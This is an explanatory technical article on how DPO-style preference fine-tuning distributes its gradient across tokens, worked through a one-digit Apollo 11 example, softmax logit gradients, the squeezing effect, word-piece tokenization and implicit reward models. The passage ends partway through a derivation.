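# How preference-based fine-tuning assigns credit across token sequences

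## What a preference pair tells the model, and what credit means

Preference-based fine-tuning is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after it has learned to produce text. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Training changes the model's parameters so that the better response (the chosen one) becomes more probable relative to the worse (the rejected one). Developers use preference pairs because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. The label applies to a whole response, but the model produces a response one token (a small unit of text) at a time, and training acts on the probability of each token. Credit assignment is the problem of how the judgment on the whole response gets divided among its tokens.

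Take the question of when Apollo 11 reached the Moon, with these two answers:

- Chosen: Apollo 11 reached the Moon in 1969, with three astronauts aboard.
- Rejected: Apollo 11 reached the Moon in 1968, with three astronauts aboard.

The sentences differ in one digit of the year. A judge who knows the date marks the first as better, and the dataset records only that mark. A reader sees at once that the label is about the year, but the training data don't indicate which part of the sentence it refers to.

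### Tokens and the probability of a response

The units are tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. A tokenizer, which developers fix before training the model, splits the text into tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a tokenizer that has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and splits every number into single digits. With this tokenizer, "1969" is four tokens, and the two Apollo answers differ in only one of them.

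At each position the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_v is the logit of token v, its probability is

π(v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The letter π stands for the policy, which is the usual name for the model under training when one treats it as a probability distribution over next tokens. The probabilities add up to one, so one token can gain only if others lose. Suppose that a model, after the words "Apollo 11 reached the Moon in 196", gives the digit 8 a probability of 0.50, the digit 9 a probability of 0.40, and everything else 0.10 together. The wrong year is then slightly more likely than the right one, and the logit of 8 stands about 0.22 above the logit of 9.

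The probability of a full response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this product. Taking logarithms makes it a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

with x for the prompt and y for the response. Everything that follows about tokens depends on this sum, because it is the only place where a quantity belonging to the response breaks up into quantities belonging to tokens. The conditioning matters as well. The words "with three astronauts aboard" occur in both Apollo answers, but in one they follow 1969 and in the other 1968, so their log-probabilities are different terms and may have different values.

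### From imitation to comparison

Before a model sees any preference pairs, it usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of those responses. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write the updates of many training methods in terms of the gradient of each token's log-probability, multiplied by a number they call the gradient coefficient. In SFT that coefficient is 1 at every token. If the chosen Apollo answer were an SFT example, the token "Apollo" and the final digit of the year would have the same coefficient, and the wrong answer would not affect the update.

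Preference training normally starts from the SFT model and keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference model, as a baseline. The copy doesn't have to stay in memory. For its DPO runs, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computes the reference log-probabilities for all pairs once, before the first update, and then reuses the stored values.

To learn from a comparison, one needs an assumption about how comparisons come about. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and sets the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response y⁺ to the rejected response y⁻ at

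P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. The model assigns a reward to the complete response and does not divide it among tokens.

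Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, fits this reward explicitly. Developers build a separate reward model by taking a copy of the SFT model, adding a layer that outputs a single number, and training it on preference pairs until it scores chosen responses higher than rejected ones. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the expected score, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Wang and colleagues count four networks in memory at once in the standard form: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a network that estimates expected reward.

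### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, removes the separate reward model. The derivation begins with the goal that the older route pursues. For a given prompt, find the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over those same responses of log(π/π_ref), and it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The constant β sets the price of moving.

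This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model according to reward:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

with Z(x) as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy has no influence on the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π_opt itself.

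Nobody can compute it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. With the LLM-jp-4 vocabulary there are about 10^106 strings of just twenty tokens. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around instead and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The intractable term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a prediction of the judge's choice in terms of two probabilities that one can compute. Putting the policy under training in the place of π_opt, and asking it to make the recorded choices likely, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

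L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] ).

Each logarithm in square brackets is a log-ratio, the log-probability of the response under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The log-ratio times β is the response's implicit reward, and the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +0.7 for the chosen Apollo answer and −3.8 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.45 and the loss has fallen to 0.49. Log-ratios of −3.8 and −8.3 would give the same margin and loss, even though both answers would have become less probable than at the start.

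The effect of a given β depends on whether the code normalizes by response length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* sums log-probabilities over the response in its standard DPO runs, as the derivation requires. For a model from the OLMo family, it uses that family's variant, which divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, and sets β to 5. In a 50-token response, each token's log-ratio is then multiplied by 5/50, or 0.1, the same factor as in the Apollo example.

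The derivation treats a whole response as a single choice. Individual tokens appear only when we expand log π(y | x) into a sum of per-token log-probabilities. The reward is split among tokens because the model generates text one token at a time, not because a judge divided it that way.

### Where preference pairs enter current training

Recent post-training recipes typically combine SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026). The order of these stages and the source of the preference labels vary.

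*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, places DPO between SFT and a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. To make preference pairs for the reasoning models, the developers took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B. They assumed that the larger model's response was better, and nobody compared the two. They had found that further SFT on the large model's responses made their own model worse. Those same responses became useful when paired with poor ones, which suggests that the model learned from the contrast. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 66.2 after SFT to 70.7 after DPO. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 37.0 to 34.4.

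In *Ministral 3* (2026), DPO is the last training stage. It follows SFT for the chat models, and SFT and then reinforcement learning for the reasoning models. Both use an online version of DPO, in which the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model estimates the probability that one is better than the other. That probability replaces the hard label, so each response counts as the winner to some degree. A response that loops endlessly loses automatically.

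### Three meanings of credit

When researchers speak of the credit of a token, they may mean any of three quantities.

*Gradient credit is* the push that an update gives to a token's log-probability. In DPO, the gradient raises the log-probabilities of the chosen response's tokens and lowers those of the rejected response's tokens, with the same weight for every token in the pair.

*Reward credit* is a token's share of a response's implicit reward, measured after training. The implicit reward is β times the sum of the token log-ratios, so each token's share is β times its own log-ratio. That share reflects the cumulative effect of training, including training on all the other pairs.

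A token's *contribution to the judgment* is how much it affected the judge's preference. One could measure it by changing a piece of the response and asking the judge again. Removing the remark about the astronauts from both Apollo answers would not change the preference, but changing the 9 to an 8 would make the answers identical, so the judge would have no reason to prefer either.

The Apollo pair is simple enough to show the three side by side. The log-ratios in the table are invented and add up to the totals of +0.7 and −3.8 used above.

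| Part of the answer | Direct push from this pair | Log-ratio in chosen | Log-ratio in rejected | Share of margin | Did it matter to the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apollo 11 reached the Moon in 196" | None | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0% | No |
| Last digit of the year | 9 up, 8 down | +0.8 | −2.5 | 73% | Yes |
| ", with three astronauts aboard." | Up after 1969, down after 1968 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 27% | No |

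Both answers open with the same tokens in the same context, so the terms for those tokens cancel in the loss and this pair does not directly change their probabilities. They can still end up with a log-ratio of −0.4, because other pairs affect them and all tokens share the model's parameters. A reader who looked only at the chosen answer's token rewards would conclude that training had penalized these words, even though this pair gave no evidence for or against them.

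All three senses of credit agree at the digit. The probability of the 9 has risen from 0.40 to 0.89 and that of the 8 has fallen from 0.50 to 0.04, which is the change the judge would have asked for. The three senses differ at the closing phrase. The phrase follows a different year in each answer, so its terms do not cancel, and the update makes it more likely after 1969 and less likely after 1968. In the invented numbers, the phrase accounts for over a quarter of the margin, although the judge had no opinion on it.

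Real pairs are seldom this simple. Two independently written responses differ nearly everywhere, and the difference that decided the judge's choice may be a small part of the total. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) discusses this problem in medical reports, where findings that matter to a clinician are mixed with variations in wording that do not, and plain DPO on whole reports fails to isolate the findings. One can ask the judge for the reason, but the answer is additional data. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses a language model to distil people's written justifications for their choices into general principles. Its DPO stage trains on the preference pairs.

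In some recipes, tokens can receive credit even though no judge evaluated them. No one judged the individual responses in the *Olmo 3* pairs that come from a large and a small model, so a token can contribute only to the difference between the two models' output, whatever that difference is. For the reasoning models in *Ministral 3*, the developers remove the thinking text before the reward model scores a response, so the thinking tokens cannot directly influence the score. They still receive gradient credit if the loss covers the full generation.

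## How one comparison becomes a gradient on every token

The DPO loss for a pair is L = −log σ(m), where m is the margin between the two implicit rewards. Training lowers L by moving the model's parameters a small step against the gradient, which is the list of L's derivatives with respect to the parameters. The gradient depends on how fast the loss changes with the margin and how the margin changes with the parameters.

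The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), and 1 − σ(m) equals σ(−m), so dL/dm = −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so its terms in the margin are constants and vanish on differentiation:

∇m = β [ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ].

The product of the two, with its sign flipped, is the direction of the training step:

−∇L = βσ(−m) [ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ].

Rafailov and colleagues give this formula in the main text of their paper. Their appendix mistakenly swaps the two rewards inside σ, which would put the most weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

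The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum too:

−∇L = w [ Σₜ ∇log π(y⁺ₜ | x, y⁺₁ … y⁺ₜ₋₁) − Σₜ ∇log π(y⁻ₜ | x, y⁻₁ … y⁻ₜ₋₁) ], with w = βσ(−m).

The pair weight w depends on the pair as a whole and has no index t, so every token of the chosen response has the factor +w and every token of the rejected response has −w. In the Apollo pair, the deciding digit and the full stop have the same factor, as they would in SFT.

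### The push on the logits

Equal factors don't produce equal pushes, because each factor multiplies a different vector. The logits show the difference most clearly. The log-probability of token v is

log π(v) = z_v − log Σ_u exp(z_u).

Its derivative with respect to the token's own logit z_v is 1 − p_v, where p_v is the token's current probability. With respect to the logit of any other token u, the derivative is −p_u. In vector form,

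∇_z log π(v) = e_v − p,

where p lists the probabilities of the whole vocabulary and e_v is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of v and zeros elsewhere. A chosen token therefore pushes the logits by w(e_v − p), and a rejected token pushes them by −w(e_v − p).

At the start of training the margin is 0, so with β = 0.1 the pair weight is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If a chosen token already has a probability of 0.9, the gradient on its own logit is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 in magnitude. If its probability is 0.1, the gradient is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, nine times as large. The gradient is close to zero for a chosen token that the model already predicts with near certainty.

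Over a full response, this strongly concentrates the push on the less predictable tokens. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, of which 80 are easy to predict (probability 0.98) and 20 are not (probability 0.3). The easy tokens receive a total push of 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 in units of w, and the others receive 20 × 0.7 = 14. A fifth of the tokens therefore receives about 90% of the push, although w is the same for every token. A surprising adjective gets a large push for the same reason as a surprising date, whether or not either affected the judge's choice.

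The last digit of the year in the Apollo pair is a special case, because both answers reach it from the same context. The model gave the 9 a probability of 0.40 and the 8 a probability of 0.50. The chosen answer pushes the 9 up by 0.030 and the 8 down by 0.025. The rejected answer pushes the 8 down by another 0.025, and since all the probabilities at a position are linked, it also pushes the 9 up by 0.020. The totals are +0.05 and −0.05, exactly the pair weight, and the pushes on all other tokens cancel. The probabilities drop out of the sum:

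w(e₉ − p) − w(e₈ − p) = w(e₉ − e₈).

At the first position where two responses differ, the pair therefore pushes the two competing tokens at full weight, regardless of their probabilities. At later positions the contexts differ, so the factor 1 − p returns.

### Pushing down an improbable token

The same formula has a less welcome effect on rejected tokens, because it pushes unlikely tokens down more than likely ones. If a rejected token has a probability of 0.9, the update lowers its logit by only 0.005. If its probability is 0.001, the update lowers its logit by 0.04995, almost the full pair weight.

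The pair weight does not correct for this, because it depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. At the start of training every margin is zero, so a rejected response that the reference model would almost never write has the same weight as one it writes often. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) identifies this as a gap in the loss, since the rejected term does not account for whether a response is already extremely improbable. It proposes weakening the gradient only for such responses, because many rejected responses remain informative.

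Lowering the probability of an already improbable token also changes the probabilities of the other tokens. If the rejected token has a probability of 0.001 at some position and three alternatives have 0.7, 0.2 and 0.099, the rejected term raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, for example by 0.035, 0.010 and 0.005. If the logits move by exactly those amounts, the leading alternative gains about 0.0056 in probability. The rejected token loses less than 0.0001 because its probability was already so low. Nearly all of the gain comes from the other two alternatives, which together lose about seventy times as much as the rejected token, although the preference pair contains no evidence against either of them.

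*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives this redistribution, known as the squeezing effect, and shows that it gets worse as the rejected token gets less probable. Much of the theory comes from a simplified model. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the rejected term as gradient descent with a negative learning rate in multiclass logistic regression, which lacks the many layers of a language model. For models that take both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces unstable training to the rejected part of the logit gradient, especially on "easy negatives", rejected responses from which the model has little left to learn.

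### Are token gradients inversely proportional to probability?

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about improbable tokens. They write the gradient of a token's log-probability as ∇π/π and call it "inversely proportional to the likelihood of each token". A token 10⁷ times less likely than the others would then dominate the gradient. They are describing a regularization term they add to the loss, but the same expression appears in the DPO gradient. They also cite *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which discusses it for preference losses in general.

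The identity is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because the numerator also depends on the probability. With respect to the logits,

∇_z π(v) = π(v)(e_v − p),

so π(v) cancels when one divides by it, and what remains is e_v − p again. The length of that vector is never more than √2. The gradient with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ(e_v − p), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. J varies from one context to another, and some positions may have larger gradients for that reason, but no factor of 1/p appears.

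The derivative of the loss with respect to the probability itself does contain a factor of 1/p. The table gives the size of the derivative with respect to each of the three variables for a token in a pair with weight 0.05.

| Probability of the token | With respect to its log-probability | With respect to its logit | With respect to its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
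| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.04995 | 50 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 500,000 |

The large derivatives in the last column are with respect to the token's probability, which no optimizer adjusts directly. A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, and when a probability is near zero, even a large change in the logit changes it only slightly. This exactly offsets the large derivative. A token with probability 10⁻⁷ therefore gets a gradient on its logit about 1.1 times that of a token with probability 0.1, whereas inverse proportionality would make it a million times larger.

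The measurements that seem to support the claim fit the bounded version equally well. Yoon and colleagues computed the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) for each token in ten sampled sentences, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model (2024). Most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones. Over training, the norm had a strong negative Spearman correlation with the token's probability. But a Spearman correlation compares only rankings, and 1 − p and 1/p rank tokens in the same order. Most of their experiments used SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, but they report the same pattern for DPO.

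They also ran a Shapley analysis, which divides the variation in a quantity among its inputs. It attributed more of the variation in ‖∇π‖/π to the denominator than to the numerator. Since π is a factor of both, this is weak evidence for a 1/p law. A plot of the norm against the probability would be a better test. A 1/p law predicts a hundredfold difference on average between tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, while the softmax formula predicts a difference of about 11%, apart from whatever J contributes.

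Improbable tokens still dominate the update, because confident ones contribute little to it. Im and colleagues also found that large changes are concentrated in few tokens. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another 2024 model, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10, making that token about 22,000 times less probable. They suggest that the large gradients of improbable tokens may be the cause. A bounded push could produce the same result over many updates, because the push on an improbable rejected token shrinks only when the pair weight does, even as the token's probability falls.

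### Is the derivative larger for the rejected response?

The formula for the gradient shows that the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to log π(y⁺ | x) and log π(y⁻ | x), the log-probabilities of the whole chosen and rejected responses, both have magnitude βσ(−m) for every pair and at every stage of training. This contradicts a proposition in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), which states that the derivative for the rejected response is larger in magnitude when the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one.

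The proposition cites *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which instead differentiates with respect to the probability ratios x₁ = π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x) and x₂ = π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x). The derivatives simplify to −w/x₁ and w/x₂. The ratio of their sizes is x₂/x₁, which is below 1 whenever the margin is positive. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) has the same calculation with plain probabilities, where the ratio is π(y⁻ | x)/π(y⁺ | x). Both results are correct, and Raheja and Pochhi's version would be too if one replaced its log-probabilities with probabilities.

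The relative size of the chosen and rejected derivatives depends on the variable used. For the trained Apollo pair, with log-ratios of +0.7 and −3.8, the rejected derivative is 90 times the chosen one with respect to the ratios, but both are 0.039 with respect to the log-probabilities.

Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones, which they offer as a reason models struggle to learn preferred responses. They present the argument without experiments. They also treat x₁ and x₂ as if training could adjust them directly, but training adjusts the model's parameters. Equal steps in log-probability would have the opposite effect on raw probabilities. For example, a 1% rise adds 0.004 to a chosen response's probability of 0.4, while a 1% fall takes only 0.0004 from a rejected response's probability of 0.04.

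A milder asymmetry does develop in the logits. Suppose that a chosen token and a rejected token at different positions both start with probability 0.5, and that training moves the chosen token to 0.9 and the rejected token to 0.1. The factor 1 − p has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 for the chosen token and risen from 0.5 to 0.9 for the rejected one. At that point, an update pushes the rejected token's logit nine times as hard as the chosen token's. The intuition that DPO ends up working mainly on the rejected side is therefore partly right, but the cause is the softmax at each position, since the loss itself weights the two responses equally.

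### How the pair weight changes during training

The pair weight lies between 0 and β. It is close to β when the policy has moved strongly in the wrong direction on a pair, equals β/2 at a margin of zero, and approaches zero as the margin grows, so pairs the model has learned gradually stop contributing. In 2023 experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that their method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

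The constant β enters the weight twice, once as a multiplier on the whole expression and once as the factor that converts a gap between log-ratios into a margin. The table shows the pair weight for the two values of β that Rafailov and colleagues used, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts.

| Log-ratio of chosen minus log-ratio of rejected | Pair weight at β = 0.1 | Pair weight at β = 0.5 |
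|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

With the larger β, a pair starts with five times the weight it has with the smaller β, but that weight is almost zero by the time the gap reaches 20. With the smaller β, the weight falls more slowly, so the pair keeps changing the policy for much longer and the policy can move further from the reference model. This agrees with the original objective, in which β scales the penalty for that movement.

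Because the weight depends on movement relative to the reference model, it can fall almost to zero while the policy still favors the rejected response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this as a weak-gradient problem. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 60 higher than the chosen one, which is possible for long responses. If training narrows that difference to 10, the gap between the log-ratios is 50, the margin at β = 0.1 is 5, and the pair weight has dropped to 0.0007. At that point, the policy is still about 22,000 times more likely to produce the rejected response.

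All tokens in the pair share the same weight. If an early difference in wording has already produced a large margin, the gradient shrinks on every token, including the one that decided the judge's choice, even if the model still gets that token wrong.

### From pushes to parameter updates

The logits are outputs of the network, and training cannot set them one by one. It changes parameters that all positions share. For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the change in the log-probability of some token s is approximately

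Δ log π(s) ≈ η Σₜ cₜ ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩,

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the update, gₜ is the gradient of the log-probability of token t, ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ is the inner product of two gradients, and cₜ is +w or −w for the pair that t belongs to. The token's own term in the sum is its direct push. The others are side effects, and they are large where two tokens have similar gradients. A chosen token can lose probability if similar tokens in rejected responses outweigh its own term. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the version of this formula for two whole responses, in which the change in each depends on the gradient of the other. They also observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient norm. That is a difference between gradient vectors, which the equal derivatives with respect to log-probability leave open.

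Most training code then modifies the gradient before applying it. Gradient clipping, in its usual form, shrinks the gradient of a whole batch when its norm exceeds a fixed limit. This scales the contribution of every token in every pair by the same factor, so their relative sizes within the batch don't change. But a batch with many surprising tokens is more likely to exceed the limit, and each of its tokens then counts for less than a similar token in a batch that wasn't clipped.

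The optimizer also affects the size of each update. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. RMSprop divides each parameter's derivative by a running average of that derivative's recent size. If all derivatives double, the average soon doubles too, and the step returns to its former length. The β in front of the pair weight therefore largely cancels, but the β inside σ still affects how much one pair counts relative to another. For the same reason, the steps need not shrink in proportion as the pair weights decline over training.

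RMSprop also rescales each parameter separately, which changes the direction of the step. Parameters that usually have small derivatives are scaled up relative to the others, so a token that acts mainly through them influences the update more than its logit push would suggest. In the formula for Δ log π(s), the plain inner product becomes a weighted one. The widely used Adam optimizer adds momentum, an average over recent gradients, so each step also includes pushes from earlier batches. The statements about +w and −w are therefore exact for the gradient but only approximate for the update.

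### Losses that change only the scalar

Many alternatives to DPO keep the margin m but apply a different function to it. In Raheja and Pochhi's notation, DPO uses −log σ(m), identity preference optimization (IPO) uses (m − 1)², and SLiC-HF, a method for calibrating sequence likelihoods with human feedback, uses max(0, 1 − m). Differentiating these functions changes the σ(−m) in DPO's pair weight to 2(1 − m) for IPO. For SLiC-HF, it becomes 1 when the margin is below 1 and 0 otherwise.

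At a margin of 0, the scalar is 0.5 for DPO, 2 for IPO and 1 for SLiC-HF. At a margin of 2, the values are 0.12, −2 and 0. DPO is still widening the margin at that point, SLiC-HF has stopped, and IPO has reversed, lowering the probabilities of the chosen response's tokens and raising those of the rejected response's tokens until the margin returns to 1. These differences affect how far training goes on each pair but not how the gradient is divided within a response, because the same scalar multiplies e_v − p at every token.

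Yuan and colleagues extend this to more losses by giving the chosen and rejected responses a scalar factor each. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), for instance, adds a term that rewards a high log-probability for the chosen response, which increases the factor on its tokens without changing the factor on the rejected tokens. Length normalization also fits this form because it divides each response's factor by its number of tokens. Yuan and colleagues note that the version of IPO in TRL, a popular training library, averages log-probabilities over tokens, whereas the original paper sums them. In all these cases, all tokens in a response still share the same factor. To weight tokens within a response differently, a loss needs a factor for each token. ConfPO, for example, sets the factor to zero for tokens whose probability is above the response's average.

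## Words split into pieces, and spellings that count as different tokens

The boundaries between tokens depend mainly on how often strings occur in text. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a tokenizer, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several pieces. The pieces need not match the meaningful parts of a word. *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023) contrasts a byte-pair tokenizer, whose pieces for "tulip" end in "lip", with a segmenter based on word structure, which splits "carefully" into "care", "ful" and "ly".

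### How a split word divides its gradient

Suppose that a chosen answer about the Moon landing mentions regolith, the loose material on the lunar surface, and that the tokenizer splits the word into three pieces. The split and the probabilities in this table are illustrative, and the pair weight is 0.05, as before.

| Piece | Probability | Push on its own logit | Share of the word's push |
|---|---|---|---|
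| " reg" | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 97% |
| "ol" | 0.97 | 0.0015 | 3% |
| "ith" | 0.999 | 0.00005 | 0.1% |

The first piece receives nearly all of the gradient because few continuations are possible after it. The whole word has a probability of about 0.048, and a single token with that probability would receive a push of 0.0476, so the split hardly changes the total. The split would matter more if the uncertainty were spread across the pieces. Three pieces with a probability of 0.37 each make a word about as improbable as this one, but their pushes add up to 0.0945, about twice the push on the single token.

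A model usually decides on a word at its first token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states this as a rule and calls the later pieces "largely deterministic", but it offers no measurements, and the Apollo pair is a counterexample because the uncertainty there is in the last digit of the year. Words that start with the same piece are also exceptions. If one answer recommends hydroxyzine and the other hydralazine, and both names start with the piece " hyd" in the same context, the model can favor one name over the other only from the next piece on.

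Many tokenizers attach a space to the beginning of the next word, so only the next token shows that a word has ended. If the tokenizer splits "bulbs" into "bulb" and "s", then "the bulb in" and "the bulbs in" first differ after "bulb", where one continues with " in" and the other with "s". When the singular is preferred, the gradient credit for it therefore goes to " in" rather than to "bulb", which both versions share.

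The guide also claims that rare words get a higher total KL penalty because they have more pieces, but having more pieces isn't enough to raise the penalty. The log-ratios of the pieces add up to the log-ratio of the word, and a piece that both the policy and the reference model predict with near certainty adds almost nothing. A longer split raises the penalty only if the policy's probabilities for the later pieces also differ from the reference model's.

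### What entropy measurements suggest

The best available evidence about word pieces is indirect and comes from entropy. The entropy of a next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, so the most likely token had a probability above 0.998. Among frequent tokens, those with the lowest average entropy were often word suffixes, fragments of code or parts of formulas. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also reports low entropy for these kinds of tokens. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) links entropy to the gradient by showing that, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median probability of the sampled token falls steadily as entropy rises.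 Low-entropy positions therefore tend to have a small 1 − p.

These measurements come from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where the model writes the text itself. But preference pairs often contain text from people or other models, and a misspelling or an unfamiliar name can make even the last piece of a word improbable.

Later pieces of a word are also less predictable than the rule about first tokens implies. In *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) sampled 512 complete next words in each context from GPT-2 small (2019). Whole words consistently had higher entropy than first pieces, and the difference is the average uncertainty left after the first piece. The relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions. They note that the gap may be smaller in models with larger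 vocabularies, where more words are single tokens.

Nobody appears to have published direct measurements of how a preference update divides its gradient among the pieces of a word. One could measure this by recording each token's gradient during DPO, grouping the tokens by word, and comparing first pieces with later ones.

### When the same word is a different token

A tokenizer may have separate tokens for "moon", "Moon" and each with a leading space. The model receives them as unrelated numbers, as it would a pair of synonyms. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, counted tokens as near duplicates if they differed only in spacing, capitalization or a plural ending. Near duplicates' share of the vocabulary ranged from 35% for Llama 1 and 2 to 46% for Claude 2.1.

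Credit can pass between such tokens, but only indirectly. The logit of token v is the inner product ⟨u_v, h⟩, where h is the hidden state, a vector that the network computes from the context, and u_v is the token's output vector. When v is a chosen token, the update acts on both:

- It moves u_v toward h, which raises the logit of v. It moves the output vector of every other token away from h, in proportion to that token's probability. A likely synonym therefore loses more than an unlikely word.
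- It moves h toward u_v and away from the average output vector. This tends to raise any token whose output vector resembles u_v, including a synonym.

A synonym can thus gain or lose, depending on which effect is larger.

Schäfer and colleagues tested how well a small model shares what it learns between copies of a token. They made a duplicate of every token and chose between the two copies at random wherever the token occurred in the training text. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 22.7, compared with 21.9 on the ordinary text and 25.3 on half of the ordinary text. If the model had shared nothing between copies, its perplexity should have been near 25.3, since it saw each copy half as often. It therefore shared much of what it learned, but not all, and needed about 17% more data to make up the difference. Merging real near duplicates made the models considerably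 worse, so spaces and capitals evidently carry useful information. The experiment covered pretraining on about 1.2 billion tokens, in which both copies appeared in the same kinds of context. A preference dataset is far smaller and may contain only one of the two spellings.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated how this affects the ranking of responses in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model that computes ⟨a, h(x, y)⟩, where h(x, y) is the hidden state after the complete response and a is a trained vector, the reward head. The two can share the same starting model, preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss, but earlier studies found that the implicit reward usually ranks unseen responses less accurately.

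Their explanation starts from a single training step on a pair (x, y⁺, y⁻) and its effect on the reward of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. To keep the algebra simple, they hold the hidden states fixed and train only the reward head or the output vectors. For the explicit model, the change is

Δr = ησ(−m) ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩.

Only hidden states appear in this formula. If a paraphrase has a hidden state similar to that of the chosen response, its reward rises, even if the two have no words in common. For the implicit model, the change is approximately

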